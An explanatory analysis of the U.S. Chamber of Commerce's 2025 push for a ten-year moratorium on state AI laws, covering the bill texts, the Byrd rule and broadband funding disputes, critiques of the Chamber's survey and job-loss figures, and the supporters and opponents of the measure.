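# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

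## What would the moratorium have done, and how did it get into a budget bill?

In May 2025 the U.S. House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce campaigned for the measure. The Chamber is the country's largest business lobby, a private membership organisation that is not part of government. Its Chamber Technology Engagement Center, or C_TEC, handles AI policy. On its web page, *Chamber Technology Engagement Center*, the unit describes its work as promoting technology's role in the economy and advocating policies that bring growth, innovation and jobs.

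### Why supporters chose a budget bill

Federal law can displace state law, an effect lawyers call preemption. Congress usually does this by replacing state rules with national ones, but it included no national rules in the moratorium. Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, saw the moratorium as a fallback, because ordinary preemption would have required Congress to commit to a policy of its own. Supporters had a precedent in the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which barred new state taxes on internet access for an initial three years.

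As a separate bill, the moratorium would probably have stalled in the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 votes and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, avoids that requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), it limits debate in the Senate, so a bill can reach a final vote without a three-fifths majority. The bill can then pass with a simple majority.

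In return, the bill has to stay on the subject of the budget. The Byrd rule lets any senator object to "extraneous" matter, and overriding a valid objection takes 60 votes. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six definitions of extraneous matter, two of which were relevant to the moratorium. A provision is extraneous if it doesn't change federal spending, revenue, or the "terms and conditions" on which the government spends or collects money. It is also extraneous if its budgetary effects are "merely incidental" to its policy effects. The Senate parliamentarian, who in 2025 was Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on both questions.

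A provision's form matters a great deal under these tests. In 2015 Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that Americans hold health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that repeal broke the rule, then accepted a version that kept the requirement but cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. Some people argued that the two versions had the same effect. The moratorium's sponsors later tried to rework their provision in a similar way.

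Their first attempt to tie the ban to the budget was weak. The House Energy and Commerce Committee placed it next to $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernise its computer systems with commercial AI. Bracy reported in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee* that the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, argued that the ban would "protect the integrity of this project". As Zweifel-Keegan reconstructed the reasoning, a patchwork of state laws would slow the spread of commercial AI and so hamper the government's purchases. He expected, understandably, that critics would call this contrived. The Congressional Research Service describes a qualifying term or condition as one whose removal would change projected spending, but the department would have had the same $500 million with or without the ban.

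### The House text

The committee released its draft late on Sunday, May 11, and approved it 29 to 24 early on May 14. The whole package failed in the House Budget Committee on May 16, but Republican leaders revived it, and it passed the House 215 to 214 on May 22, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

The ban was a single sentence in section 43201(c), which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces. For ten years from enactment, no state "or political subdivision thereof", such as a city or county, could enforce any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban covered both existing and future laws. Legislatures could still have passed AI laws, but nobody could have enforced them until the ten years ended.

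The ban's reach depended on its definitions. The bill defined an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran "in whole or in part" on AI. It defined an automated decision system as any computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produced a score, classification or recommendation and materially influenced or replaced a human decision. The second definition covered a lot of software that few people would call AI, such as a conventional statistical formula for pricing insurance. Zweifel-Keegan counted 19 states with comprehensive privacy statutes, most of which had provisions specifically on automated decisions. The moratorium would also have suspended those provisions for the decade, while leaving the rest of each statute in force.

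The exceptions were harder to follow. The text spared laws whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline permits, zoning and procurement for it. It also allowed substantive requirements on AI, such as rules on design, documentation or civil liability, if they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated AI the same way as other systems doing comparable work. Fees and bonds had to be reasonable, based on cost and the same for AI as for those other systems.

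The Chamber's assurance that existing law would go on protecting people depended on the exception for generally applicable laws, which was poorly drafted. The text joined the exception's conditions with "and", so, read literally, it required a law to satisfy all of them. An ordinary civil rights statute would fail the first, because its main purpose is not to speed up the adoption of AI. The measure's supporters did not read it that way. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that states would remain free to use consumer protection laws that did not target AI, and Zweifel-Keegan also read the draft as sparing technology-neutral laws. A court might have spared a general ban on discrimination by holding that it does not "regulate" AI, but only a lawsuit would have settled the question.

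The moratorium changed in two ways between committee and the floor. The first change limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which probably left states free to govern their own agencies' use of AI. For that reason, *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), a paper for an advocacy group critical of the measure, judged that the ban would be unlikely to block a New Hampshire law on AI in state agencies. The second change exempted any provision "to the extent that" breaking it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would help preserve enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

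### The Senate's broadband condition

On June 5 the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, released its own version, which tied the ban to a large sum of federal money. A committee aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the rewrite, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). The House's blanket ban would likely have failed the rule, in the view of Inside Global Tech (2025), a blog of the law firm Covington.

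The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, runs the fund. *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner 2025), by a former NTIA chief counsel, reports that shares ranged from $27 million for the U.S. Virgin Islands to $3.3 billion for Texas. By the end of 2024 the agency had "obligated", or legally committed, all of the money to 56 states and territories, but they still needed further approvals before they could draw most of it.

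TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints the June 5 text in full. That text added $500 million to BEAD and allowed the fund to be spent on AI infrastructure. From the day of enactment, the NTIA could not commit BEAD money to any state that failed to comply with the moratorium. States had to certify that they were complying, and the agency could "deobligate" (take back) money already committed to a state that was not.

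The text also dropped the exception for criminal penalties and relaxed the one for generally applicable laws, which no longer had to treat AI and comparable systems alike. Cruz's staff had added a funding condition, but the ban remained mandatory for every "eligible entity", which meant every state, whether or not it wanted new money.

A revised text dealt with that. The parliamentarian cleared it over the weekend of June 21, and the committee published it on June 25. The moratorium was now a "temporary pause" that applied only to states to which the NTIA obligated BEAD money on or after the date of enactment. The revision also reserved $25 million of the new funds for bulk purchasing contracts for AI infrastructure. Sources told Axios (2025) that this had helped the provision get cleared, as had official estimates that now showed a small budgetary effect from individual parts of it.

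### How much money was at risk

Cruz presented the result as an optional grant. In *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, a one-page summary from the Senate Commerce Committee, his staff wrote that the pause would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to take part of the new $500 million. This had a basis in the bill's text, since the condition applied to money obligated after enactment, and the agency had obligated the original $42.45 billion months before.

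Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that the whole fund was at stake. She pointed out in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text also restricted money obligated for spending by "any other subgrantee". Subgrantees are the companies that build the networks, and states had not yet committed any money to them. She gave the example of Utah, which had a $317 million allocation and a law requiring businesses to disclose the use of generative AI. Even if Utah asked for no new money, she argued, it would have to certify compliance before paying its broadband builders. If it refused, the NTIA could take the $317 million back and either offer it again with the AI condition attached or give it to another state.

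In *The AI Moratorium*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, took a position between those of the two senators. They agreed with Cruz that the main condition covered only new obligations, but found that the clause on taking money back "clearly and unambiguously" applied to all $42.45 billion. A state that accepted any of the new money and later broke the pause, even by accident, could therefore lose its entire allocation. A state that declined the new money faced a less direct risk. If the Commerce Department withdrew its old grant for some other reason, such as poor performance, the AI condition would apply when the department awarded that money again.

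This seems the most careful reading of the June 25 text. It makes Cantwell's automatic freeze possible but not certain, and it shows how much the committee's summary had left out. Weiner added that if Cruz had wanted to reach only the $500 million, he could have simply cross-referenced that appropriation. She also noted that the NTIA's decisions on BEAD are unusually hard to challenge in court, so the agency's own reading would have mattered a lot. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes the NTIA, had posted that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", though an optional grant could do that only if every state took it.

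The parliamentarian reopened her review. On June 27, she found the provision in order "as long as the conditions only apply to the new $500 million", according to Senate Democrats quoted in Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Cruz declared the issue settled. In *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank opposed to the pause, acknowledged that that day's new draft fixed nearly every problem it had raised. But Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, considered the problem unresolved in the June 30 text.

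By that date, with a five-year compromise under consideration, Cruz's office itself was saying that a state could lose existing BEAD money if it had taken the new funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Whether a state could really refuse the new funds was still in dispute. Cantwell maintained that Lutnick could withhold approval of a state's broadband plan until the state accepted them.

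### What an AI hiring law would have faced

Illinois passed a law in August 2024, HB 3773, that bars employers from using AI in employment decisions where it causes discrimination, or where it uses zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI in these decisions. Haykel rated the law "likely" to fall under both the House text and the Senate text of June 5.

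Suppose a company's screening software marks down applicants from certain zip codes. Under the House text, Illinois could not have enforced its zip code rule or its notice rule for ten years, even if it gave up federal money. It might still have brought a case under the older, general ban on discrimination in hiring. Daniel Pietragallo, a former Colorado assistant attorney general, suggested a similar approach to the IAPP, saying a state could sue over the conduct as an unfair practice without mentioning "automated decision making." But Illinois would have had to prove discrimination in the ordinary way, and without the notice rule, people might never have learned that software was involved.

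Under the Senate text of June 25, Illinois would have had to decide whether to accept a share of the $475 million left after the purchasing contracts, or about $8.5 million if the money were divided evenly among 56 states and territories. Cruz read the text as allowing Illinois to turn the money down and keep both its hiring law and its broadband grant. According to Cantwell's reading, even if the state turned the money down, it would still have had to certify that it was not enforcing the law to keep the grant.

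If Illinois had taken the money, it would have had to suspend its hiring law, HB 3773, for ten years, and it would have risked its full BEAD allocation if it failed to comply. The Commerce Department would have enforced the pause, but Bullock and Arnold thought that private companies could probably invoke it in court too, since courts had allowed private suits under similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act. An employer that Illinois sued under HB 3773 could have asked the judge to dismiss the case.

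## What did the Chamber argue, and does its evidence support it?

Before 2025, the Chamber wanted Congress to override state privacy laws, but its published position on AI was more modest. In 2022 it set up a bipartisan commission, led by two former members of Congress, to study how to regulate AI. The commissioners warned in the Chamber's *Commission on Artificial Intelligence Competitiveness, Inclusion, and Innovation* (2023) that "A failure to regulate AI will harm the economy". They advised lawmakers to enforce existing laws first and then fill any gaps with rules proportionate to the risk. In their executive summary, they did not ask Congress to override state law.

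In November 2023, the Chamber called for a "preemptive national data law" in an article that a local chamber reposted (The Chamber of Commerce, *Regulating AI*, 2023), but that law would have governed personal data. On AI, it urged Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, to veto a state bill, SB 205, which required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Polis signed the bill in May 2024.

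In *Empowering Small Business* (2024), a report on a survey of small firms, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce again treated privacy and AI differently. It called for "strong preemption of state privacy laws", but on AI it only asked state governments not to rush and repeated its commission's advice against "one-size-fits-all bans, pauses, or rules".

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. TechTarget reported that Google asked the White House to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules" on advanced AI. In the introduction to its March 14 comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) praised light regulation and restated the gap-filling approach but did not mention state laws. Less than three months later, the Chamber was backing a ten-year halt to nearly all state AI laws.

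The Chamber's advice against bans and pauses concerned restrictions on AI itself, so its support for the moratorium was not strictly a reversal. But it had based that advice on the idea that different uses of AI may need different rules, and the moratorium would have suspended state rules on hiring software, insurance pricing and chatbots alike.

### The case the Chamber made in June 2025

Richards (2025), the executive director of C_TEC, told the House Oversight Committee on June 5 that the Chamber "strongly" supported "a 10-year moratorium on state AI regulations". He added that differing state rules would make it more expensive to modernise federal computer systems. Guthrie had linked the moratorium to the budget in the same way. Richards (2025) published an article on June 6. On June 9 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published a letter to the Senate's two party leaders, which state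 and local chambers had also signed.

All three documents used the word "moratorium". On June 30, the day before the Senate vote, the Chamber's chief policy officer instead called the measure a "national learning period" and objected to critics who called it a "ban" (Bradley, 2025). "Learning period" drew attention to what Congress would do with the time, but the bill did not require Congress to do anything.

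The Chamber mainly argued that complying with many state laws is harder for small firms than for large ones, because a small firm has to pay for much of the same legal advice out of far less revenue. Richards called the result "a tax on mom-and-pop shops".

The letter's signatories also argued that strict states would set the rules for everyone. Companies want to sell one product nationwide, they wrote, so they would design it to comply with the laws of states that regulate AI, and customers elsewhere would get a more limited product. This is plausible, but it weakens the cost argument a little. A company that follows the strictest law everywhere has one set of rules, perhaps a burdensome one, instead of fifty. It would face both burdensome rules and many sets of them if state duties accumulated or conflicted, but the Chamber gave no example in these documents of two AI laws that a company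 could not obey at once.

The Chamber also argued that Congress needed time. Richards and Bradley both cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 federal law against exploitative deepfake images, as proof that Congress could legislate on AI. But Congress passed it while states were free to write their own AI laws. The previous Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, passed none of the more than 150 AI bills counted in *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025). The Chamber could reply that this was why Congress needed longer. But suspending state laws would also have removed one of industry's reasons to press for a federal law, and the letter's signatories expected Congress to regulate only "as necessary".

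### Whether existing law would have been enough

The Chamber responded to safety concerns by arguing that existing law would still protect people. Richards wrote that state attorneys general could still enforce consumer protection, privacy and discrimination laws against AI "just like any other digital tool". Bradley was more careful, writing that they could enforce such laws "so long as those laws apply to all technologies, not just AI". Both pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would keep its powers over unfair and deceptive practices.

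Under the sponsors' reading of the bill's exceptions, this claim was right about general bans on fraud or discrimination. It was less reliable for privacy laws with rules on automated decisions, such as the Texas law that gives people the right to opt out of some profiling. Haykel thought the moratorium would "possibly" void that right.

Even Bradley's narrower test would have been hard to apply. In 2024 Tennessee extended its law on the commercial use of a person's name and likeness to cover AI imitations, including imitations of a person's voice. A court might have looked at the whole statute, called it generally applicable and let the state enforce it, or looked only at the 2024 amendment, called it an AI law and suspended it. Haykel expected litigation over the question.

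Haykel examined 16 enacted state laws. He judged that the moratorium would likely void six, possibly void eight and probably spare two, which governed state agencies' own use of AI. The six were Colorado's SB 205, two Illinois laws on AI in hiring, a Utah law on disclosing generative AI, and two California transparency laws. He acknowledged that the moratorium's sponsors probably did not intend it to cover several of the eight uncertain cases, such as limits on addictive social media feeds for children. Haykel's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the measure, and he picked the laws to illustrate five areas of policy, so we can't infer from his results what share of all state AI laws the moratorium would have voided.

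The six likely cases alone show a gap in the Chamber's assurance, because they create duties that general laws don't contain. One of the California laws requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train generative AI. An attorney general could not enforce that duty through an ordinary fraud statute, because a company that doesn't disclose its training data has not necessarily deceived anyone.

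### The figures in the June 9 letter

The signatories first cited "more than 1,000" state and local bills in 2025. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that favours preemption, later counted 1,134 state bills for the full year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States enacted 131 of them, about 12%. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, counted far fewer, with 260 measures introduced and 22 passed by June 27, 2025, according to CFO Dive.

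A business does not have to comply with a bill that fails, so enacted laws are the better measure of the patchwork. CCIA counted 131 new laws in a year, which is still a lot for a small firm to check. But many state AI laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes or music copyright. Young and colleagues, who criticized Colorado's law, cited an IAPP count of only four states with a broad AI framework.

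Two of the letter's other figures are about the benefits of AI and have no bearing on state law. The signatories cited a forecast by the accounting firm PwC that AI would contribute $15.7 trillion to the global economy by 2030, and a finding by the software company Salesforce that 91% of small and medium-sized businesses using AI expected it to raise their revenue. To support the moratorium, the signatories would have needed to compare those benefits under differing state laws and under a single national rule. They simply asserted that the growth would "only be possible" with a consistent national standard.

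According to the letter, 25% of small business owners were not using AI because of legal or compliance concerns, a figure from the Chamber's own 2024 survey. But Teneo Research, which ran the survey, put that question only to firms that did not use AI. About 60% of firms were in that group, since 40% reported using generative AI, so the figure amounts to roughly 15% of all firms. Owners could also choose several reasons, and more of them said they didn't know enough about AI (31%) or didn't see how it would help (31%). The question didn't mention state law, so an owner worried about copyright or a client's confidential data could have given the same answer.

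The signatories also wrote that a majority of small businesses worried about the cost of complying with other states' laws. The figure was 51%, a point lower than the year before. Owners were responding to a statement about state laws on "privacy, AI, and technology" together, so an owner worried only about privacy law would have agreed with it.

Teneo surveyed 1,100 firms. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true share could have been slightly below half. That margin is only a rough guide, because Teneo ran the survey online and deliberately included extra firms from eight states. In its pages on individual states, the Chamber used the word "majority" even for Florida (49%), Ohio (47%) and Texas (47%).

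The signatories left out a relevant finding. When Teneo described typical state AI rules, such as disclosure and risk assessments, 30% of firms said they were very well prepared to comply, and another 38% said they were fairly well prepared.

### Stronger numbers in the 2025 survey

The next survey produced a much better figure for the Chamber, but too late for the campaign. Teneo questioned 3,870 firms between June 6 and June 26, 2025, and the Chamber published the results that August in the fourth edition of *Empowering Small Business*. This time 65% worried about differing state laws, up 14 points. A sample of that size leaves little doubt that most of the firms Teneo reached were concerned.

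How much opinion changed is less certain. The statement still combined privacy, AI and technology. Agreement also rose by 15 to 19 points on four statements unrelated to regulation, including that technology had helped firms with supply chains and staffing. Teneo may have reached a different mix of firms, or firms more inclined to agree with any statement.

In another prominent result from Teneo's survey, 77% of small businesses using AI said limits on their access to it or their use of it would hurt them. Most would presumably object to losing a tool they rely on, whether a state or Congress took it away, so the figure can't show that they objected to differing state laws.

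Firms also felt readier to comply than the Chamber's summary suggested. The Chamber wrote that fewer than one in three were well prepared for state AI rules, but that counts only the 31% who chose "very well" and leaves out the 55% who chose "fairly well". Among firms not using AI, the share citing legal concerns rose to 28%. But far more firms now used AI, so non-users with legal concerns fell from 15% to about 12% of all small businesses.

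### The estimate of lost jobs

In November 2025 the Chamber tried to calculate the cost of the patchwork of state AI laws. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber's C_TEC, estimated what would happen if the requirements of Colorado's SB 205 applied nationwide. They used software from REMI, a company that models regional economies, and built on the Colorado study by Young and colleagues. That study came from the Common Sense Institute, a research group that business and community leaders founded and that describes itself as a voice for free enterprise.

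The two teams ran several scenarios, with very different results:

| Source | Area | Assumption | Jobs lost | GDP lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues | Colorado | Production costs rise 1% in six sectors | About 40,000 | Over $4 billion |
| Young and colleagues | Colorado | Technology sector's contribution to growth falls about 40% | 30,359 | $5.5 billion |
| Young and colleagues | Colorado | Only the cost of complying in personnel decisions | 1,480 | $171 million |
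| Crenshaw and Richards | United States | Small firms' AI investment slows by 0.17% | 92,000 | Not given |
| Crenshaw and Richards | United States | Productivity falls 1% | 713,000 | $53.7 billion |

The Colorado figures and the national estimate of 713,000 jobs are for 2030. Crenshaw and Richards quoted the Colorado loss as 40,000 jobs and $7 billion. The $7 billion is economic output, which is larger than GDP because it also counts goods and services that businesses sell to one another.

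The 40,000-job estimate depends on an assumed 1% rise in costs, which nobody had measured. The Common Sense Institute (2025) said it chose 1% partly because data were scarce and partly to show that even a small burden could do serious damage. It called the assumption conservative, but 1% of all production costs in sectors as large as healthcare and finance is a lot of money. The estimate for personnel decisions assumed a narrower cost, an increase in employers' spending on HR technology, and its projected losses were far smaller.

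The 1% fall in productivity has an even weaker basis. Crenshaw and Richards wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects" it for Colorado, but the institute had borrowed the assumption from The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that put the cost of similar rules there at $38 billion. The Common Sense Institute said the Florida result rested "solely" on that assumption, and that the 1% stood for growth that might not happen rather than an actual decline. Crenshaw and Richards did not explain where their 0.17% slowdown in AI investment came from.

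The national and Colorado figures are hard to reconcile. Colorado has less than 2% of the country's population, yet its estimated loss of 40,000 jobs is more than 40% of the national estimate of 92,000. Scaling up the Colorado figure by population would give over two million lost jobs, about three times the higher national estimate. Some of the difference is reasonable, because firms can leave a state that raises costs, which the model counts as a loss to that state, but have fewer places to go under a nationwide rule. Mostly, though, the estimates differ because the two teams used different assumptions in the model.

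A more basic problem is that Crenshaw and Richards modelled the same rules in every state. They estimated what strict regulation might cost, and a federal law with Colorado's requirements would presumably cost about as much. Their model omits the cost of having different laws in different states, which was the Chamber's complaint, and any benefits to people whom the rules might protect from discrimination.

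Colorado never put the law into effect. It was due to start on June 30, 2026, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. In April a judge approved the state's agreement to hold off enforcement, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty of care against discrimination. Companies must still tell people when they use AI in important decisions about them.

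A law can discourage investment before it takes effect, and some Colorado businesses argue that this one did. *Colorado's AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion article in The Colorado Sun, cites a report by the Colorado Chamber Foundation that the law helped drive technology companies away. Actual departures would be better evidence than a forecast, but the article's figures of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion match the institute's technology scenario, so they are projections too. The institute based them on a finding that European start-ups raised about 40% less per deal after the EU's 2018 privacy law. Applying that reduction to venture capital alone gave an estimated loss of 764 jobs in Colorado. The estimate reached 30,359 only when the institute assumed a similar cut in the whole technology sector's contribution to growth.

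### What the evidence does support

The Chamber's basic point about small firms is sound, and not all of its opponents disputed it. Haykel accepted that preemption could prevent a fragmented set of rules and spare start-ups high compliance costs. One figure in the November article comes closer to an actual compliance cost. Crenshaw and Richards estimated that California's new rules on algorithms, privacy and cybersecurity would cost a small business there nearly $16,000 a year. They then applied that figure to 29.2 million small businesses in other states, although only firms that do business in California and fall under its rules would have to pay it.

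None of this evidence favours a moratorium over a national law. A firm that struggles with several states' disclosure rules would also benefit if Congress replaced them with a single national rule, and its customers would keep some protection. The Chamber recommended a similar approach in its 2025 survey report, published a month after the Senate vote, which asked for a national AI framework that would preempt comprehensive state AI laws and leave attorneys general free to enforce technology-neutral laws.

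## Who joined the Chamber, and who opposed the moratorium?

The Chamber gave the campaign a long list of supporters from senators' home states, which technology companies could not easily supply. It published its June 9 letter with 187 names, six of them national bodies and the rest state or local groups from 44 states. One chamber, which serves Grand Forks in North Dakota and East Grand Forks in Minnesota, is listed under both states. Two other entries look like repeats, since a Northwest Valley chamber appears under both Arizona and California, and a "Wyoming Chamber of Commerce" appears next to a "Wyoming State Chamber of Commerce". The list therefore contains between 184 and 186 separate organisations.

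The other national signatories were the Meat Institute, the Independent Petroleum Association of America, and associations of career colleges, wholesalers and makers of food equipment. Only associations signed the letter, so no AI developer is on the list, but an AI company could have supported it through a local chamber. The chambers of Cupertino and Mountain View, where Apple and Google have their headquarters, both signed.

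Of the state and local signers, 33 were from California and 13 from Arizona, together a quarter of the total. No statewide chamber from the four most populous states (California, Texas, Florida and New York) signed, though the Chamber may not have asked them. The state chambers of Tennessee and Arkansas signed even though both states had passed AI laws.

A senator who hears from Meta or Microsoft may suspect that the company wants to avoid rules on its own products. The same request from a chamber in Chillicothe, Ohio, or Keokuk, Iowa, seems to come from businesses that use AI. But a signature shows only that a chamber's leaders were willing to support a common text, not what their members thought or whether any local firm had struggled with a state AI law. The signatories gave no example of such a firm.

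### Other supporters

Technology trade groups separately made much the same case. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, told the Senate that a patchwork of state laws created "an impossible compliance burden". CCIA (2025) predicted that a "consistent approach" would keep American developers competitive abroad, though the moratorium would have made the rules more consistent mainly by suspending state laws.

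INCOMPAS, a trade group for network builders and online services, offered a fuller defence. Its chief executive, Pickering (2025), told Guthrie on May 19 that the measure was "not a permanent preemption" and would last up to ten years or until Congress passed a federal law. He added that states could still regulate many narrower uses of AI, including to protect children online. Neither description fits the House text well. It set a ten-year period with no clause to end it early, although a later Congress could have repealed it. It also covered automated decisions in hiring and insurance, which are fairly narrow uses.

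Pickering also argued that the provision complied with the Byrd rule because the $500 million for government AI systems was nearly 5% of the Commerce Department's annual budget. But the size of that funding did not make the ban itself budgetary.

Seven small-business groups sent lawmakers a joint letter on June 27. They included the National Small Business Association, the U.S. Hispanic Chamber of Commerce and U.S. Black Chambers (2025). In the letter, the seven groups repeated the Chamber's 25% figure as though it covered all small businesses.

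The groups also cited an estimate that California's proposed rules on automated decisions would cost each business between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year. They acknowledged that California had since made those rules less burdensome, so the estimate was already out of date. The estimate also covered only one state's rules, and the groups gave no evidence for their claim that costs would grow "exponentially" as other states passed laws.

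Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group led by Grover Norquist, argued that AI was "plainly interstate commerce" and therefore a matter for Congress. Norquist cited the 1998 internet tax law as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because that law covered only taxes, while the moratorium would have suspended rules on subjects such as hiring, chatbots and training data.

The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

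### Lobbying money

The Chamber spent $19.8 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2025, more than any other organisation, according to The Fulcrum. Meta spent $5.8 million in the same quarter, Amazon $4.5 million, Google $3.2 million and OpenAI's for-profit company $620,000, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).

These totals don't show what anyone spent on the moratorium, because an organisation reports a single sum for each quarter and lists the issues it lobbied on. The Chamber's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the following quarter lists subjects from missile technology to overdraft lending, with no separate amounts.

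The totals don't show a surge in spending by supporters either. The Chamber spent only $10,000 more than in the first quarter, before the House committee released the moratorium, and Meta's spending fell from $8 million. Anthropic, an AI developer whose chief executive opposed the measure, raised its spending from $360,000 to $910,000. It reported lobbying on the budget bill's AI provisions, but also on export controls and competition with China.

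Issue One, a campaign group that opposed the moratorium, was more willing to connect the measure to lobbying spending. In *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, its analyst Minkin mentioned the measure alongside the $36 million that eight technology companies spent on lobbying in the first half of 2025. The Chamber alone spent about $39.6 million in the same period. Both sums cover all the issues these organisations lobbied on, so they are better evidence of general access to Congress than of effort on this provision.

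### State and local officials

On May 16, two days after the House committee approved the measure, 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) reports that they urged Congress to let states protect people from the risks of AI. The Chamber expected such officials to rely on existing law, but many of them evidently did not think it was enough.

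On June 3, 260 state legislators from all 50 states followed with a letter opposing the moratorium. MacKenzie, in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, counted 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. The signers made up less than 4% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, but the nearly even split between the parties made it hard to treat the opposition as partisan.

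The legislators wrote that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *State Lawmakers Oppose Proposed 10 Year Freeze on AI Laws Regulations* (2025). They also argued that states respond to new problems faster than Congress and that state laws can become the basis for better federal ones, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. One counterargument from the Chamber was that the strictest states would set the rules for everyone.

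The National Conference of State Legislatures also opposed the moratorium. It based its position on a resolution that passed unanimously in August 2024, before the House bill existed, according to Tabin (2025), in *Written Testimony on behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*. In mid-May the National Conference of State Legislatures (2025) counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states and Puerto Rico. Less than four weeks later, the Chamber and its co-signatories put the number at more than 1,000, probably because they used a broader definition of an AI bill.

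Six associations of state and local governments and their officials wrote to congressional leaders on June 26. One was NASCIO (2025), which represents states' chief information officers. The associations objected that tying federal money to the moratorium would penalise rural and underserved communities that depend on it. Cruz said a state could turn down the new broadband money and keep its laws. That only partly answers the objection, because the places with the worst internet service would find the money hardest to refuse.

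The next day, 17 of the country's 27 Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the group (Arkansas Governor's Office, *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*). The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the budget bill, so Republican leaders could not dismiss them as opponents of President Trump's agenda.

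The governors gave examples of the laws they wanted to keep. Arkansas had set copyright guidelines for generative AI, protected people against unauthorised use of their likeness, and banned sexually explicit AI images of real people. The governors also cited Utah's disclosure law, and complained that the moratorium would suspend such laws while states waited for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress.

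The governors also responded to Pickering and Norquist's argument that state rules would hold the country back against foreign competitors. They agreed that competition with China mattered, but wrote that America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people" to win it. They overstated their case when they wrote that states would lose the right to regulate AI "in any way". The sponsors read the moratorium as still allowing states to apply their general laws to AI.

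A statewide business group had signed the Chamber's letter in eight of the 17 states: Alaska, Arkansas, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wyoming. A senator from Tennessee could therefore find the state chamber and the Republican governor on opposite sides, which must have made the Chamber's list of local supporters less persuasive.

### Consumer, civil rights and child safety groups

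About 140 civil rights, consumer, labour and arts groups had already written to Congress on May 19. One of them, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), published the letter. The groups called the measure a "total immunity provision" and wrote that a company would be unaccountable even if it deliberately designed a harmful algorithm. They overstated the measure's effect, because a victim could still have sued under general laws on fraud, negligence or discrimination.

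They argued more persuasively that without state transparency rules, regulators would often be unable to learn enough about an AI system to enforce even general laws. This answers the Chamber's assurance about existing law, because a general ban on discrimination is of limited use if nobody can detect discrimination.

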